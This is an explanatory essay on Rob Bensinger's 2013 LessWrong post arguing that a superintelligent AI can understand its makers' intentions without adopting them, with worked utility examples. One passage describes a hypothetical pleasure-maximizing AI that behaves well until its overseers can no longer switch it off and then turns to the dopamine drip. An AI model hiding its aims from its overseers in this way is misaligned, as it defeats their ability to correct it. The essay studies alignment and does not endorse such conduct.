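# "The genie knows, but doesn't care": the 2013 argument that an AI can understand its makers' intentions without adopting them

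## The post and the ideas it takes for granted

"The genie knows, but doesn't care" argues that an AI clever enough to understand exactly what its makers wanted might still not do it. Its goals would come from whatever they built into it at the start, and learning later what they had meant would not by itself change those goals.

Rob Bensinger published "The genie knows, but doesn't care" on 6 September 2013 on LessWrong, a web forum where people discuss human reasoning and the long-run risks of AI. He was answering critics, chiefly the AI researcher Richard Loosemore, who had argued in a 2012 article that a machine able to outwit humanity could hardly misunderstand its instructions. Bensinger's view was close to that of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on making very powerful AI safe, but one commenter pointed out that he was unaffiliated with it.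 That was probably true, though the comment is the only direct evidence. According to MIRI's *Rob Bensinger* staff page, he joined in 2013, but the page doesn't give the month. In March 2014, MIRI (2014) listed him among its recent hires, working part-time with the institute's co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky on describing open problems in the field. On his LessWrong profile, Bensinger gives his job as communications at MIRI and adds that his posts on the site express his own views.

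### The vocabulary

Bensinger wrote for readers who shared a set of terms and a picture of how advanced AI would arrive. They used *superintelligence* to mean an AI far better than any human at nearly every intellectual task. A chess program that beats every grandmaster does not qualify, because it can only play chess. A superintelligence would write better software than its programmers and could predict what they would say about a plan before they saw it.

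The post assumes that people would build a superintelligence indirectly, by writing a *seed AI*, a weaker first program that rewrites itself until it is superintelligent. Suppose the seed is slightly better than its programmers at improving AI software. It produces a version of itself that is a little better still, and that version finds improvements its predecessor missed. If the gains compound fast enough, the result is an *intelligence explosion*, a rapid rise in ability as an AI repeatedly improves itself. People on the forum called this "FOOM". The programmers write only the seed's code, and each version then writes the next.

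To talk about what such a machine is after, Bensinger uses the idea of a *utility function*: a rule that scores outcomes, which an agent's choices try to make as high as possible. Give a machine one point per paperclip and offer it two plans. One is certain to yield 100 clips; the other has an even chance of yielding 300 or none. The expected scores are 100 and 150, so the machine gambles. In general it picks the action *a* for which this sum is largest:

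Σ P(*o* | *a*) × U(*o*)

The sum runs over the possible outcomes *o*. P(*o* | *a*) is the probability the machine assigns to outcome *o* if it takes action *a*, and U(*o*) is that outcome's score. The machine uses what it learns about the world to update P, not U, which it has from the beginning.

A *terminal goal* is something an agent pursues for its own sake, and an *instrumental goal* is one it pursues only as a means to something else. Most people want money instrumentally and their children's happiness terminally. For the machine in the example, paperclips are the terminal goal, while steel, electricity and the goodwill of the factory's owner are useful only while they lead to more paperclips.

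A superintelligent version of that machine is the *paperclip maximizer*, a stock example on LessWrong. It would turn whatever matter it could reach into paperclips, including people, because their bodies contain usable atoms and their survival earns no points. It would bear them no grudge. The goal is deliberately silly, so that readers don't look for wickedness in the machine as they would if it wanted conquest. Bensinger uses the example for his own failed AI, which understands perfectly well that its programmers would be appalled but keeps turning the energy of the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own, into paperclips.

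In 2013, *Friendly AI* meant an AI whose goals reliably serve human values even when it is far more powerful than humans. The capital letter marks a much higher standard than the everyday word suggests. An AI that serves people well only while they can still switch it off is not Friendly. When a commenter on the post objected that no human being is Friendly by this standard, others agreed. Another commenter pointed to the value of cooperation in nature and in human society. Bensinger answered that humans do cooperate but are not Friendly in this sense, and that they have failed to destroy the planet largely because each of them is weak. He thought a human with unlimited power would almost certainly leave the world much worse off. He uses the phrase "Friendliness Theory" throughout for the knowledge of how to specify Friendly goals exactly enough to put them in code, which nobody yet had.

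In the summary at the top of the post, he also relies on "the five theses", which MIRI was publicising at the time. These are that an intelligence explosion can happen; that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any terminal goal; that most terminal goals lead to the same instrumental ones, such as gathering resources and staying in operation; that no short description captures what humans value; and that a description which omits even one part of what they value may lose nearly everything worth having. He does not defend the theses there, and his argument does not depend equally on all of them. Someone who doubts the intelligence explosion can still accept that an AI might know what people want without pursuing it, but has less reason to fear that the programmers will get only one try.

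### Why a genie

In stories, wishes go wrong because the genie either hates the wisher or tries to please him and fails. Both kinds of genie have recognisably human minds. Bensinger wanted a different kind, one that understands the wish and bears no ill will but acts on its own values. Those values include doing what the wisher meant only if somebody gave the genie that value.

The genie metaphor also suits the subject because a wish is a few words long and the power behind it is enormous. But a later commenter on LessWrong complained that "doesn't care" suggests a servant who hears an order and ignores it. The machine Bensinger describes, if anything, pursues the goal in its code too faithfully. It is indifferent only to the gap between that goal and the one its programmers had in mind.

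Bensinger marked his post as a follow-up to three older ones by Yudkowsky, and the genie comes from the first on his list, *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (2007). Yudkowsky made his case there with an imaginary device called the Outcome Pump, which has no mind (and is not an AI, as he stressed in a note he added in 2024). It contains a small time machine that resets time unless a chosen outcome occurs, and the user can make some outcomes likelier than others by varying the chance of a reset. If that chance is 99% for heads and 1% for tails, the odds on a fair coin become 99 to 1 for tails. In his example, a fire traps your elderly mother in a building, and you are in a wheelchair and cannot go in. The pump takes no instructions in English, so you hold up her photograph, let the scanners pick out her body, and make a reset less likely the farther she gets from the centre of the building.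 The gas main explodes and throws her corpse far from the centre, which scores very well on the measure you entered. If you rule out explosions, she falls from a second-storey window and breaks her neck. You could go on adding exceptions, but you also care whether she suffers burns, whether the rescue traumatises her, and whether the family dog dies fetching help, and you cannot foresee which of these concerns the next outcome will violate. Yudkowsky concludes that "There is no safe wish smaller than an entire human morality." He argues that the only safe genie is one that already judges outcomes as you do, which would make wishing unnecessary.

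The reset probabilities amount to a utility function, and the disaster happens because that function doesn't match what you wanted. A reader might object that the pump is an unfair example because it is mindless, whereas any intelligent rescuer would know that you wanted your mother alive. Bensinger starts from this objection. He assumes that the genie fully understands what you want, and asks what in its construction would make it act on that understanding.

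The post builds on two essays by Yudkowsky. "Ghosts in the Machine" (2008) makes the point that no ghost inside a computer reads over the programmer's code and corrects it where it departs from what the programmer meant. "Truly Part of You" makes the point that a label in a program does not supply the thing it names. For example, adding a note that some code is supposed to maximise human pleasure does not change what the code does.

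### How the post proceeds

The post begins with a narrator who summons a superintelligence, wishes for his values to be fulfilled, and finds himself standing in a heap of ashes. He reasons that the AI cannot have been too stupid to understand him or too weak to grant the wish, since then it would not be a superintelligence. He also rules out hatred, because a machine would not come to hate one particular person unless someone designed it to. He concludes that the disaster was impossible and that Friendly AI must be easy. If he tells the machine to be Friendly and it understands, all is well, and if it does not understand, it is too stupid to do any harm.

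Each step of this elimination is reasonable, but the list is incomplete. It leaves out a machine that is capable, well informed and free of malice, and whose goals do not include doing what the narrator meant.

Bensinger then considers a solution that many people find natural, which is to rely on the machine's understanding of language. He distinguishes three approaches. A programmer could build an AI that follows the real meaning of instructions, then tell it in English to satisfy the programmer's preferences. A programmer could instead program the AI directly to find out what humans prefer and act on it, or work out human preferences without the AI's help and write them in. The critics favoured the first approach, and Bensinger raises seven objections to it. He concludes that skill with language is not obviously the right target, and that in 2013 it was neither easy to achieve nor a solved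 problem. He does not claim to know that programming the AI to discover preferences is the best approach.

He gives the last of the seven objections its own section because he thought it was the main source of confusion. People who say "the AI will be smart enough to work out what we meant" are thinking of the superintelligence, but the programmers have to write the seed before the superintelligence exists to help them. "Time doesn't work that way," he writes. Once they have a Friendly superintelligence, they can give it almost any other problem, but they cannot give it the problem of building the seed that will grow into it. A machine that could explain Friendliness to them perfectly would already have goals, and unless those goals gave it a reason to become Friendly, understanding the explanation would not make it so. He adds that if programmers did find code that made an AI care reliably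 about their true intentions, they would have solved the problem of Friendliness rather than avoided it.

The post closes with reasons to expect general AI, meaning AI with a human breadth of ability, before anyone has solved Friendliness. Far more people were working on general AI than on Friendliness, and Bensinger saw no reason to expect that they would all notice the problem at some point and switch to working on it. The incentives also differ, because intelligence is useful for nearly every goal, so even short-sighted people have reason to build it, whereas Friendliness is useful for hardly any goal except itself. He adds that if an attempt at a Friendly AI goes slightly wrong, the machine is more likely to keep its intelligence than its Friendliness, since intelligence will still be useful for its faulty goals. One commenter suggested that some goals might make Friendly behaviour instrumentally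 useful, and that such goals might be easier to install than Friendliness itself. That is a fair qualification to "hardly any", though the behaviour would protect people only while it remained useful.

He also argues that one can approach intelligence, but not Friendliness, by degrees. An AI slightly better than a human at improving AI can use that advantage to gain a larger one, even from a clumsy beginning. But a half-good being that edits its own moral drives is, in Bensinger's numbers, at least as likely to drift towards 40% goodness as towards 60%. This argument relies on a claim about feedback. When a machine reasons badly, its predictions fail, and its makers can easily reward it for doing better, but it is hard to set up anything that rewards a machine for increasingly correct answers to ethical dilemmas. He asserts the numbers without deriving them, and the claim about feedback is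 an empirical one that depends on how people actually build and correct such systems. The rest of his case could hold even if that claim were false, because an AI might know what its makers intended and not care even if they had decades to spare.

The thread under the post grew to 496 comments. Much of it digresses into whether a dangerous AI could be kept in a box and, at great length, whether morality is anything more than a kind of preference. Yudkowsky joined in on Bensinger's side and was sometimes impolite. Loosemore also commented, objecting that Bensinger and others had focused on a part of his article that had no bearing on its core argument. One persistent critic, who posted as Juno_Watt, was asked to continue on Bensinger's blog, and part of the debate moved there, under a piece from the same day called "The seed is not the superintelligence".

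## The charge of "dumb superintelligence"

The critics objected to disaster stories in which a machine outwits the whole human race yet botches a simple instruction. They thought no machine could be clever enough to do the first and stupid enough to do the second.

### The dopamine drip

The argument's central example comes from "Moral Machines", an article the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus wrote for the *New Yorker* in 2012. It was mostly about self-driving cars and robot soldiers. Marcus expected automated driving to become so much safer than human driving, within two or three decades, that driving yourself would be immoral and perhaps illegal, and he thought machines would need ethical systems by then. In passing, he warned against expecting an easy way to provide one. An all-powerful computer programmed to maximise human pleasure might put us all on an intravenous drip of dopamine,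 a chemical the brain uses in its reward system. He wrote that almost any easy solution leads to a genie that gives us what we asked for instead of what we truly desire.

That last sentence linked to a chapter from the Singularity Institute, as MIRI was then called, according to a LessWrong post titled *[LINK] “Moral Machines” article in the New Yorker links to SI paper*. The chapter was almost certainly *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, by Muehlhauser and Helm (2012). They imagine a "Golem Genie", named after the creature of Jewish folklore that does exactly as told, sometimes with results like a dish polished until it is as thin as paper. The genie demands a set of moral principles, which it will then enforce throughout the universe for ever. They then consider what a very powerful machine would do if its programmers gave it one moral theory or another as its goal. If the programmers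 chose human pleasure, and defined it by the brain activity that makes a sensation pleasant, the machine could use drugs or surgery to make every sensation as pleasant as possible. It could also rewire people so that lying still on the ground gave them the greatest pleasure a brain can register.

Richard Loosemore answered Marcus in "The Fallacy of Dumb Superintelligence", a 2012 article on the website of the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, a think tank. Bensinger quotes the article in his post. Loosemore argues that a machine that cannot tell maximising human pleasure from putting everyone on a drip will get most other subtle things wrong too. It will not know that a million amps would fry its own circuits, or which end of a weapon to point at the enemy. "Dumb AIs, in other words, are not an existential threat." He adds that a machine this confused throughout its development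 would never have become powerful.

An AI that is going to force a drip on everyone has to expect resistance, which is a problem for the reply that a machine could be superb at engineering and hopeless at reading people. In a comment under Bensinger's post, Loosemore pointed out that many of the subtleties such a machine must master have to do with not being outwitted when humans try to pull its plug. It would have to be excellent at predicting people, the skill it supposedly lacks. He asked why anyone would expect it to pass all those tests and flunk the first one "like a village idiot".

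The complaint was already some years old. *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip* (Loosemore, 2014) recounts that Yudkowsky had imagined training a neural network to recognise smiling human faces and then making its verdicts the goal of a superintelligence. He suggested that the machine might tile the galaxy with tiny molecular smiley faces. In 2006 the AI researcher Bill Hibbard objected that the story needs an AI intelligent enough to control the galaxy but too unintelligent to tell a tiny smiley face from a human face.

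Bensinger's other quotation is from Jiro, a LessWrong commenter who was answering Yudkowsky's story of the mother in the burning building. Jiro thought the story worked only because a genie can be clueless, and complained that people who describe an AI killing everyone to make paperclips are vague about why it does so. Jiro argued that if the AI does not know you meant "without killing anyone", it is not a superintelligence, and if it does know, you can program it to make paperclips in the way you mean. Jiro also proposed asking the machine how it will carry out the wish and making the wish only once you like the answer, but Bensinger does not quote this part.

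Bensinger told Jiro that he had picked the comment as an example of a common argument. People at MIRI cared how common the argument was and who made it. Someone in the same thread asked whether Jiro had a background in computer science, because the institute was debating who would believe that a superintelligence could not misinterpret us. Jiro declined to say.

### The argument in steps

Neither critic set the argument out formally, but together the two passages suggest something like this:

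1. An AI that could overpower humanity must understand the world very well.
2. What people mean by their instructions is part of the world.
3. So such an AI understands what people mean by their instructions.
4. An AI that understands its instructions will carry them out as people meant them.
5. So an AI that could overpower humanity will not cause a disaster by misunderstanding its instructions.

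The first three steps are strong. In the thread where Jiro had posted, a commenter called Kawoomba defended them by appealing to the meaning of "intelligence". A more intelligent agent builds more accurate models and corrects them faster. A machine with almost any goal has reason to model humans, if only because it may need to get past those confining it. So a superintelligence that regularly misread people would be like a superintelligent human who couldn't do fractions.

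Bensinger grants all this for the finished superintelligence, writing that the genie should understand your meaning better than you do. He and Loosemore disagree about the seed AI, which Loosemore's remark about development was also meant to cover. Bensinger thinks an AI can set off an intelligence explosion just by being good at writing AI software, so it might stay confused about people for much of its growth.

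He rejects the fourth step. In his image, a machine that understands your values has them on its map of the world, but that does not determine what the machine tries to bring about. Kawoomba made the same distinction. He imagined an AI built to stop cancer, which learns that people want cancer stopped so that they can live longer. It then uses its detailed understanding of human psychology to stop cancer by wiping out humanity.

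The conclusion as worded does not strictly need the fourth step. If the AI understands its instructions, it will not cause a disaster by misunderstanding them, and Bensinger can agree with that. But people want assurance that the AI will not cause a disaster at all, and that follows from its understanding only if the fourth step is true.

Jiro and Loosemore would defend that step differently. Jiro thinks programmers can make it true, because the machine already has the understanding and they only have to connect it to what the machine does. This is a claim about how hard the engineering would be, and it is weakened by the fact that programmers have to write the goal before the understanding exists. Loosemore considers a machine that acts against the plain sense of its own goal unintelligent for that reason.

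Whether he is right depends partly on what "intelligent" means. Muehlhauser and Helm use it to mean the ability to achieve any goals in a wide variety of environments. They worried that the word would mislead readers because people associate intelligence with other good qualities, so they used "machine superoptimizer" instead. By their definition, a machine that is extremely good at filling the world with paperclips does not lack intelligence. They add that its ability is no reason to expect it to be honest, be persuaded by moral argument, or decide that it has made enough paperclips.

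### The genie the wisher leaves out

Bensinger's parody depends on the same gap. The first three steps of the critics' argument let his wisher, standing in the ashes, rule out a stupid AI. The wisher then rules out a hateful one on the grounds that "chaos predicts indifference".

He has just given the right answer, indifference, without noticing. If nobody took care over how the machine would regard him, he most likely does not matter to it at all. He uses this to rule out hatred but never asks whether indifference alone could have produced the ashes.

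It could. A logging company may know exactly which birds nest in a wood, and have nothing against them, and still cut it down.

Jiro had argued to another commenter, MugaSofer, that indifferent genies did not need their own category. Jiro defined a clueless genie as one that tries to please you and fails out of ignorance, and a malicious genie as one that grants your wish in a way it knows you would not want. MugaSofer reserved "malicious" for genies that look for ways to displease you, and said the ordinary kind grants wishes without regard to what you want. Jiro called it hairsplitting to distinguish a genie that annoys you knowingly from one that does so on purpose.

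The difference between a hateful machine and an indifferent one probably doesn't matter to a victim, but it matters a lot to a programmer. Someone has to put hatred into a machine, so a project staffed by decent people can more or less rule it out. Those same people could produce an indifferent machine by leaving something out or describing it slightly wrong.

### Misreading, contradiction and indifference

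The phrase "dumb superintelligence" conflates three accounts of what goes wrong in the story of the drip, and the critics' argument works much better against some than others.

Hibbard, Jiro and the passage from Loosemore that Bensinger quotes all attack the idea that the AI would misread its instructions, for example by thinking that programmers who asked for pleasure were asking for dopamine drips. They are right to, because anyone who expects the AI to outmanoeuvre humanity cannot also expect it to make that mistake. But Yudkowsky's smiley-face example does not depend on such a mistake. In his example, the trained network supplies the goal, and the rest of the AI may be able to tell a face from a picture of one as well as anybody. The AI makes tiny smiley faces because the network gives them a high score.

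Or perhaps the AI holds contradictory beliefs, sincerely thinking that it is making people happy while knowing that every one of them is begging it to stop. Loosemore said that this had been his target all along. He denied having argued that an AI too dumb to understand "be friendly" would be too dumb to be dangerous, which he called a very different argument. His point was that the goal of making humans happy already implies that people get some say in the matter, that happiness comes in degrees, and that people may be unsure about it or not want too much of it. He said that an enormous part of human literature is about these complications. He thought that a machine that grasps none of this is not intelligent in any practical sense, and that if his opponents believed it could still endanger humanity, they had to show how.

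Loosemore had some reason to think that people at MIRI believed in such a machine. By his account, Muehlhauser, then the institute's executive director, had told a radio audience that a superintelligence might sincerely think it was making us happy when it put us on the dopamine drip. Loosemore also quotes a MIRI FAQ in which Muehlhauser describes a machine "successfully designed with motivations of benevolence" that finds it easier to rewire people to be happiest sitting quietly in jars. Loosemore remarks that most of us would question the sanity of a person who seriously suggested this as the way to universal happiness. That is a fair response to the phrase he quotes, which does describe a benevolent machine with a mad idea of benevolence. But in the same sentence Muehlhauser attributes the problem to consequences of the machine's "decision criteria" that its designers had not foreseen,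 and a machine can follow badly chosen criteria without believing anything false.

One might suspect Loosemore of winning by definition, since whenever someone describes a superintelligence that does something appalling, he can answer that no *true* superintelligence would do it. Loosemore replied to this complaint himself, saying that the "no true Scotsman" fallacy does not apply where there are substantive grounds for distinguishing two categories. He is right about the fallacy. His ground for the distinction is that a mind that contradicts itself this badly about happiness ought to contradict itself elsewhere too. This is a good ground if the machine really does hold both contradictory beliefs.

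In the remaining account, the AI knows that people hate the drip, that its programmers would be horrified, and that this is not what anyone means by happiness. But the programmers wrote a measure of brain activity into its goal and called it "pleasure", and the drip increases that measure. Bensinger defends only this account of the three.

The critics can hardly be blamed for missing the distinction, because the writers they were answering did not keep the accounts apart either. Muehlhauser and Helm give their Golem Genie "literalness", which means that it recognises only precise specifications of rules and values. That sounds like a machine that cannot follow ordinary speech. But soon afterwards they write that common sense will not mediate a superoptimizer's pursuit of its goals, which could be true even of a machine that knows what common sense recommends. They also quote a 1984 passage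 by the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, who feared both that we might find out too late that our servants had misinterpreted our goals and that a slight carelessness in design might lead powerful machines to put their own goals ahead of ours.

People's resistance makes it very implausible that the AI has misread them, but it is consistent with an AI that understands what they want and doesn't care. An AI that hides its plans for the drip until nobody can stop it must already know that people would object. Loosemore answered that a machine with that much insight would also notice that something was wrong with its own goal code, an argument he worked out more fully in 2014.

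## Knowing what was meant and wanting to do it

The critics assume that an AI that knows what people meant by its instructions will also care about carrying them out that way. "Know" and "care" are loose words, but one can define them exactly for a machine that chooses actions by their expected scores.

An AI *knows* what its programmers intended if its world model, the part that represents how things are and predicts the effects of its actions, includes that fact. Such an AI could tell you what the programmers would say about a plan. It *cares* about what they intended if following their intent is one of its terminal goals. It would then act differently if they had meant something different, even if nothing else it wanted was at stake. A shoplifter pays close attention to what the store guard wants, but only because the guard can stop him. Once the guard goes home, the guard's wishes no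 longer affect what the shoplifter does.

When a machine that maximizes expected utility learns something, it updates its probabilities but not its utility function. The new probabilities may well reverse the ranking of its plans. A paperclip maximizer that learns its steel supplier has gone bankrupt will order from another supplier, but it will still try to make as many paperclips as it can.

A machine with a fixed utility function U can still take people's intentions into account. U can score outcomes by any feature of the world, whether that is the price of steel or what the programmers meant. If U gives higher scores to outcomes that match their intent, then learning what they meant changes which plans score well, even though U stays the same. Someone has to write U that way, which is a separate and harder problem.

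If nobody can read the machine's U, we have to infer its goals from what it would do. In the thread under his post, Bensinger said that a system prefers some event if its influence would make that event more common across the environments one might have put it in. The commenter he was arguing with imagined two machines that behave identically, painting everything blue, until someone installs a button that alters all human brains so that everything looks blue. One machine presses it and stops painting, while the other ignores it and keeps painting. The commenter thought that goals were states inside a machine and that behaviour was only evidence of them, whereas Bensinger was willing to treat goals as a useful way of describing what the machine tends to bring about. Both could agree that watching the machines paint would not have shown which was which.

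### The drip and the better lives

Suppose programmers want a machine to make people happy, and it has two plans. The drip plan yields 100 units of pleasure. The better-lives plan gives people health, friends and interesting work, and yields 60. The machine is unsure what the programmers meant by happiness. It assigns probability *p* to good lives and 1 − *p* to bare pleasure.

If the makers built the machine as a pleasure maximizer, the drip scores 100 and better lives score 60. Neither score depends on *p*, so the machine chooses the drip whether *p* is 0.01 or 0.99.

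Now suppose they built it as an intent follower, which scores each plan by how well it fits what they meant. If they meant bare pleasure, the plans score 100 and 60 as before. If they meant good lives, the drip scores 0 and better lives 100. The expected scores are:

Drip: 100(1 − *p*) + 0*p* = 100(1 − *p*)

Better lives: 60(1 − *p*) + 100*p* = 60 + 40*p*

Better lives wins when 60 + 40*p* is greater than 100 − 100*p*, which means when *p* is greater than 2/7, or about 0.29.

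| *p* | Pleasure maximizer chooses | Intent follower's score for the drip | Intent follower's score for better lives | Intent follower chooses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | drip | 90 | 64 | drip |
| 0.2 | drip | 80 | 68 | drip |
| 0.5 | drip | 50 | 80 | better lives |
| 0.99 | drip | 1 | 99.6 | better lives |

The numbers are arbitrary, and different ones would move the threshold. If the better-lives plan yielded 90 units of pleasure, the intent follower would switch at 1/11, but the pleasure maximizer would still choose the drip at every value of *p*.

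At *p* = 0.1 the intent follower also puts everyone on the drip, even though it is trying to do what the programmers wanted. The critics found this machine absurd, and they were right that a superintelligence is unlikely to misunderstand people so badly. More intelligence would correct the intent follower's error, but it would only make the pleasure maximizer better at putting people on the drip.

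Only the intent follower has a reason to ask the programmers what they meant. According to Schneier on Security's *Why AI Needs a "Genie Coefficient"* (2026), human wants are always underspecified, and a competent person guesses from context or asks for clarification. At *p* = 0.2, the intent follower's best plan without asking is the drip, with an expected score of 80. If it can first get a truthful answer from the programmers, it will pick the right plan either way and score 100, so asking raises its expected score by 20 points. The pleasure maximizer will choose the drip whatever they answer, so it gains nothing by asking.

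An intent follower may not yet know what the goal it pursues is. One commenter imagined an extreme case, an AI whose goal is encrypted so that it must do an enormous computation to find out what the goal is. The AI would decrypt the goal first and then pursue it. Bensinger replied that a preference encrypted well enough should not count as a preference, since it would have no effect on what the AI did. That seems right for a code nobody will ever break, but people's intentions are not so well hidden, and an intent follower could start acting on a rough guess at once.

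### Trying the distinction on cases

One commenter pointed out that people use contraception to have sex without having children, although evolution "designed" them to reproduce. The commenter argued that having different goals from the system that designed us does not make us stupid or incoherent. A biologist may understand why humans have a sex drive and still take the pill without feeling that she has overlooked something. The example is real and involves the most intelligent animals we know of. It shows that learning where your desires came from need not replace them. But evolution had no intentions, so the biologist is not disregarding anyone's wishes, and learning what a person had wanted from her might influence her more.

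Psychopaths are a better test of that, because the rules they break are other people's. Another commenter said that psychopaths who do bad things know they are committing crimes and just don't care. In the same way, a superintelligent paperclip maximizer could know everything about human ethics and use it only to manipulate people into making more paperclips. It is disputed whether psychopaths understand moral rules as other people do or only know which acts other people call wrong. Bensinger's argument requires only the second kind of knowledge. To predict that the drip would horrify its programmers, a machine must know what horrifies them, but it doesn't have to feel any horror itself.

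Readers easily confuse not caring with not knowing. Someone in the same exchange illustrated indifference by asking whether you care about the positions of individual grains of sand on distant beaches. A reader who liked the comparison imagined a machine that chose the brightest grain, unaware that the grains formed any patterns. That machine is ignorant, and a reply explained that the whole point was that one can know and not care.

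The tennis program is the simplest case because it has no mind. A commenter imagined a program that uses Newton's laws to predict a ball's path so that it can hit the ball back with a racket. When it runs, it dodges every ball instead. Its predictions are perfect, but someone put a wrong instruction into the code, so improving its physics would only make it dodge more reliably.

Strictly speaking, this program doesn't know what its programmer wanted, because it has no model of him. Suppose he adds one that predicts from his face how annoyed he will be at each miss. Unless he also makes that prediction affect how the program moves the racket, the program will keep dodging, however accurately it predicts his annoyance.

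Something similar had happened to another commenter, who used an evolutionary algorithm to make software for converting images. Such an algorithm generates many variants of a program and keeps those that score best. Performance improved by a third, but the resulting program ignored one of the colour channels. The commenter said that adding functions to test the colours would not have helped without a change in how the scoring weighed them. The system would have contained the information that the colours were wrong, but that information would not have affected which variants survived.

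### Two senses of "mistake"

It is natural to say that the tennis program makes a mistake, and much of the argument in the thread came from the word "mistake". Alexander Kruel, a blogger and critic of MIRI who posted as XiXiDu, used the example of autocorrect software that changes "meditating" to "masturbating". He asked how a seed AI could make itself superhumanly powerful if it did not care about avoiding mistakes like that, since it would not get far if it made similar mistakes in all the problems it had to solve on the way to overpowering humanity.

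Bensinger answered that these are mistakes only if you value human intentions. If the software believes you meant to write "masturbating" when you didn't, its belief is false. But its behaviour is neither true nor false, and can be wrong only by some standard. That standard affects what happens only if an agent with enough power acts on it.

He imagined a machine whose terminal goal is to produce the outputs of a modern-day autocorrect. However intelligent it became, it would never change itself to improve on those outputs, because that would violate its terminal values. It might know that you meant "meditating", but by its own standard "masturbating" would still be the right output.

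Another commenter restated the distinction as one between a mistaken human belief about the program and a mistaken computer belief about the human. The tennis example fits the first kind, because the programmer wrongly believed that his code would hit the ball back, even though the program's prediction of the ball was right.

Correcting false beliefs helps a machine achieve its own goal. A pleasure maximizer that overestimates how much pleasure the drip gives will get less than it expected, so it does better by fixing the estimate. If people merely hate the result, its score does not fall, so it has nothing to fix. Kruel was therefore right about one sense of "mistake", since an AI full of false beliefs would not become powerful. But a powerful AI might still do things that people did not want.

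### Malice, literal-mindedness and caring as a means

By the definition, malice is closer to the opposite of not caring than to an extreme form of it. A malicious machine wants its plans to fit the programmers' intent as poorly as possible. In the drip example, it chooses better lives when *p* is below 2/7 and the drip when *p* is above it. Its choice depends on what the programmers meant as much as the intent follower's does, but in the opposite direction. The pleasure maximizer and the malicious machine will both use the drip on people who hate it, but if those people came to want the drip, the malicious machine would take it away.

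Literal-mindedness is a failure to understand what someone means by their words. Schneier on Security uses a joke in which someone looking for water is told that it is in the cells of the eggplant. In everyday life, better interpretation fixes this, by paying more attention to the situation and to what people have said before. It would not help with an AI that maximizes pleasure, which might understand hints and irony very well and would still choose the dopamine drip.

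Genie stories confuse knowing what was meant with wanting to do it because genies take orders in English. One LessWrong commenter pointed out that neither an audio waveform nor words contain a literal desire, so a genie who takes a wish "literally" has misinterpreted it. The commenter added that the real literal genie is the compiler, which translates a programmer's source code into instructions that a computer can run. The pleasure maximizer's programmers need never have given it a spoken order. They wrote down a measure of pleasure, and the compiler translated exactly what they wrote.

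The Outcome Pump, a mindless wishing device that Yudkowsky imagined in 2007, has an Emergency Regret Button, and the pump assigns a huge negative value to any future in which the user presses it. In the story, a burning beam falls and kills you when you have barely begun to reach for the button. This future scores very well because you never pressed it. The designer wanted the pump to avoid outcomes that people regret, but made it avoid button presses. A superintelligence with the same scoring rule could know exactly how much you regretted your wish and still have no reason to save you.

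Caring about people's intent only as a means is much harder to distinguish from caring about it for its own sake. Suppose the pleasure maximizer knows that its programmers meant good lives and will try to switch it off if it starts on the drip. It gives probability *q* to their succeeding, and a machine that is switched off produces no pleasure. The drip is now worth 100(1 − *q*). Nobody objects to better lives, so that option is still worth 60, and the machine chooses it whenever *q* is greater than 0.4. The programmers see their machine improving people's lives as they hoped. Once it is strong enough to bring *q* below 0.4, it changes to the drip, with the same goal it had all along. If it can plan ahead, it may produce even more pleasure by behaving well only until nobody can stop it.

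Knowing the programmers' intent can change what a pleasure maximizer does if that intent affects how much pleasure it can produce. This is why the definition of caring needs the words "as a terminal goal". The first comment displayed under Bensinger's post warned about designs that seem to work well while the AI is less capable than humans, because at that stage the AI has a motive to hide how far its aims differ from theirs.

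A critic in the thread was confident that "the marketplace will select agents that act as if they care." It probably will, but customers can judge a product only by what it does when they use it, and nearly all of that use happens while they can still return it or switch it off. An AI that maximizes pleasure but is cautious enough to behave well under those conditions might sell as well as one that follows its makers' intentions.

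### Orthogonality and moral motivation

The general form of this idea is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *orthogonality thesis*, one of MIRI's five theses, which holds that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any terminal goal. Bensinger needs only one instance of it, a superintelligence whose goals leave out what its makers meant. He could be right even if the thesis had exceptions, such as goals too complicated for a simple mind to represent. The thesis is only about whether such a machine is possible, not how likely people are to build one.

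Yudkowsky connected the orthogonality thesis to an old dispute in moral philosophy. He asked the economist Bryan Caplan to accept or deny a list of statements, which included, under orthogonality, that AIs are not automatically nice and that "moral internalism is false". Caplan (2016) agreed that AIs are not automatically nice. He found the other statements too full of jargon to be sure about and assumed that they were all roughly synonymous.

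Moral internalists believe that anyone who sincerely judges an act to be wrong is thereby motivated, at least slightly, not to do it. Externalists believe that the motivation comes from something further, such as a desire to be good. They disagree about the amoralist, a person who says that stealing is wrong but feels no reluctance to steal. An externalist can accept that he sincerely judges stealing to be wrong, while an internalist will say he means only that other people call it wrong.

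Bensinger's argument does not depend on refuting internalism, although Yudkowsky's wording suggests that the case for dangerous AI does. "My programmers meant good lives" is a claim about what certain people intended, not a judgement about what anyone ought to do, so even an internalist has no reason to think that it motivates by itself. A spy can know exactly what an enemy general wants without wanting to help him.

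A critic who hopes moral knowledge would make the machine safe needs much more than internalism. Enough intelligence would have to lead any mind to make sincere moral judgements, not just predict the ones humans make, and those judgements would have to outweigh everything else the machine wanted. Philosophers who follow Kant in deriving morality from reason alone would accept some of this, so the position isn't silly. But even they might doubt that morality requires a machine to do whatever its programmers intended.

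During the thread's digression on ethics, one commenter argued that, because of human nature, a human who does not want to be moral must be internally inconsistent or lack some relevant knowledge. The same commenter said that an AI does not have human nature, so it could be entirely consistent without acting morally. If the claim about humans held for every mind, it would be close to the premise the critics need.

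### Would a rational agent want to get things right?

It still seems odd to call a machine rational if it knows it is doing the wrong thing and carries on. A critic in the thread suggested that the AI might value getting things right because it is rational. We expect rational agents to change their minds when the evidence goes against them, and it seems arbitrary for a machine to examine everything except its own goal.

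"Getting things right" is ambiguous in the same way as "mistake". A rational machine has reason to get its beliefs right, including its beliefs about its programmers. The pleasure maximizer's programmers falsely believed that their measure of happiness captured what they wanted. The machine need never have shared that belief, and may well have concluded that the measure was terrible. But its goal is not a belief about what anybody meant, so evidence about what they meant cannot show that the goal is false. Bensinger replied that unless programmers code correct understanding into the AI's goals, then even when it understands them correctly, "that understanding won't be linked to its utility function."

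In a later discussion, a commenter observed that a machine would need a higher-priority goal of truth before it rewrote a goal for being false, and that a machine without that higher goal will, in a certain sense, not behave rationally. That is a reasonable way to use the word, but then we can't assume that a powerful AI will be rational, because it needs only accurate beliefs and good planning to outwit people.

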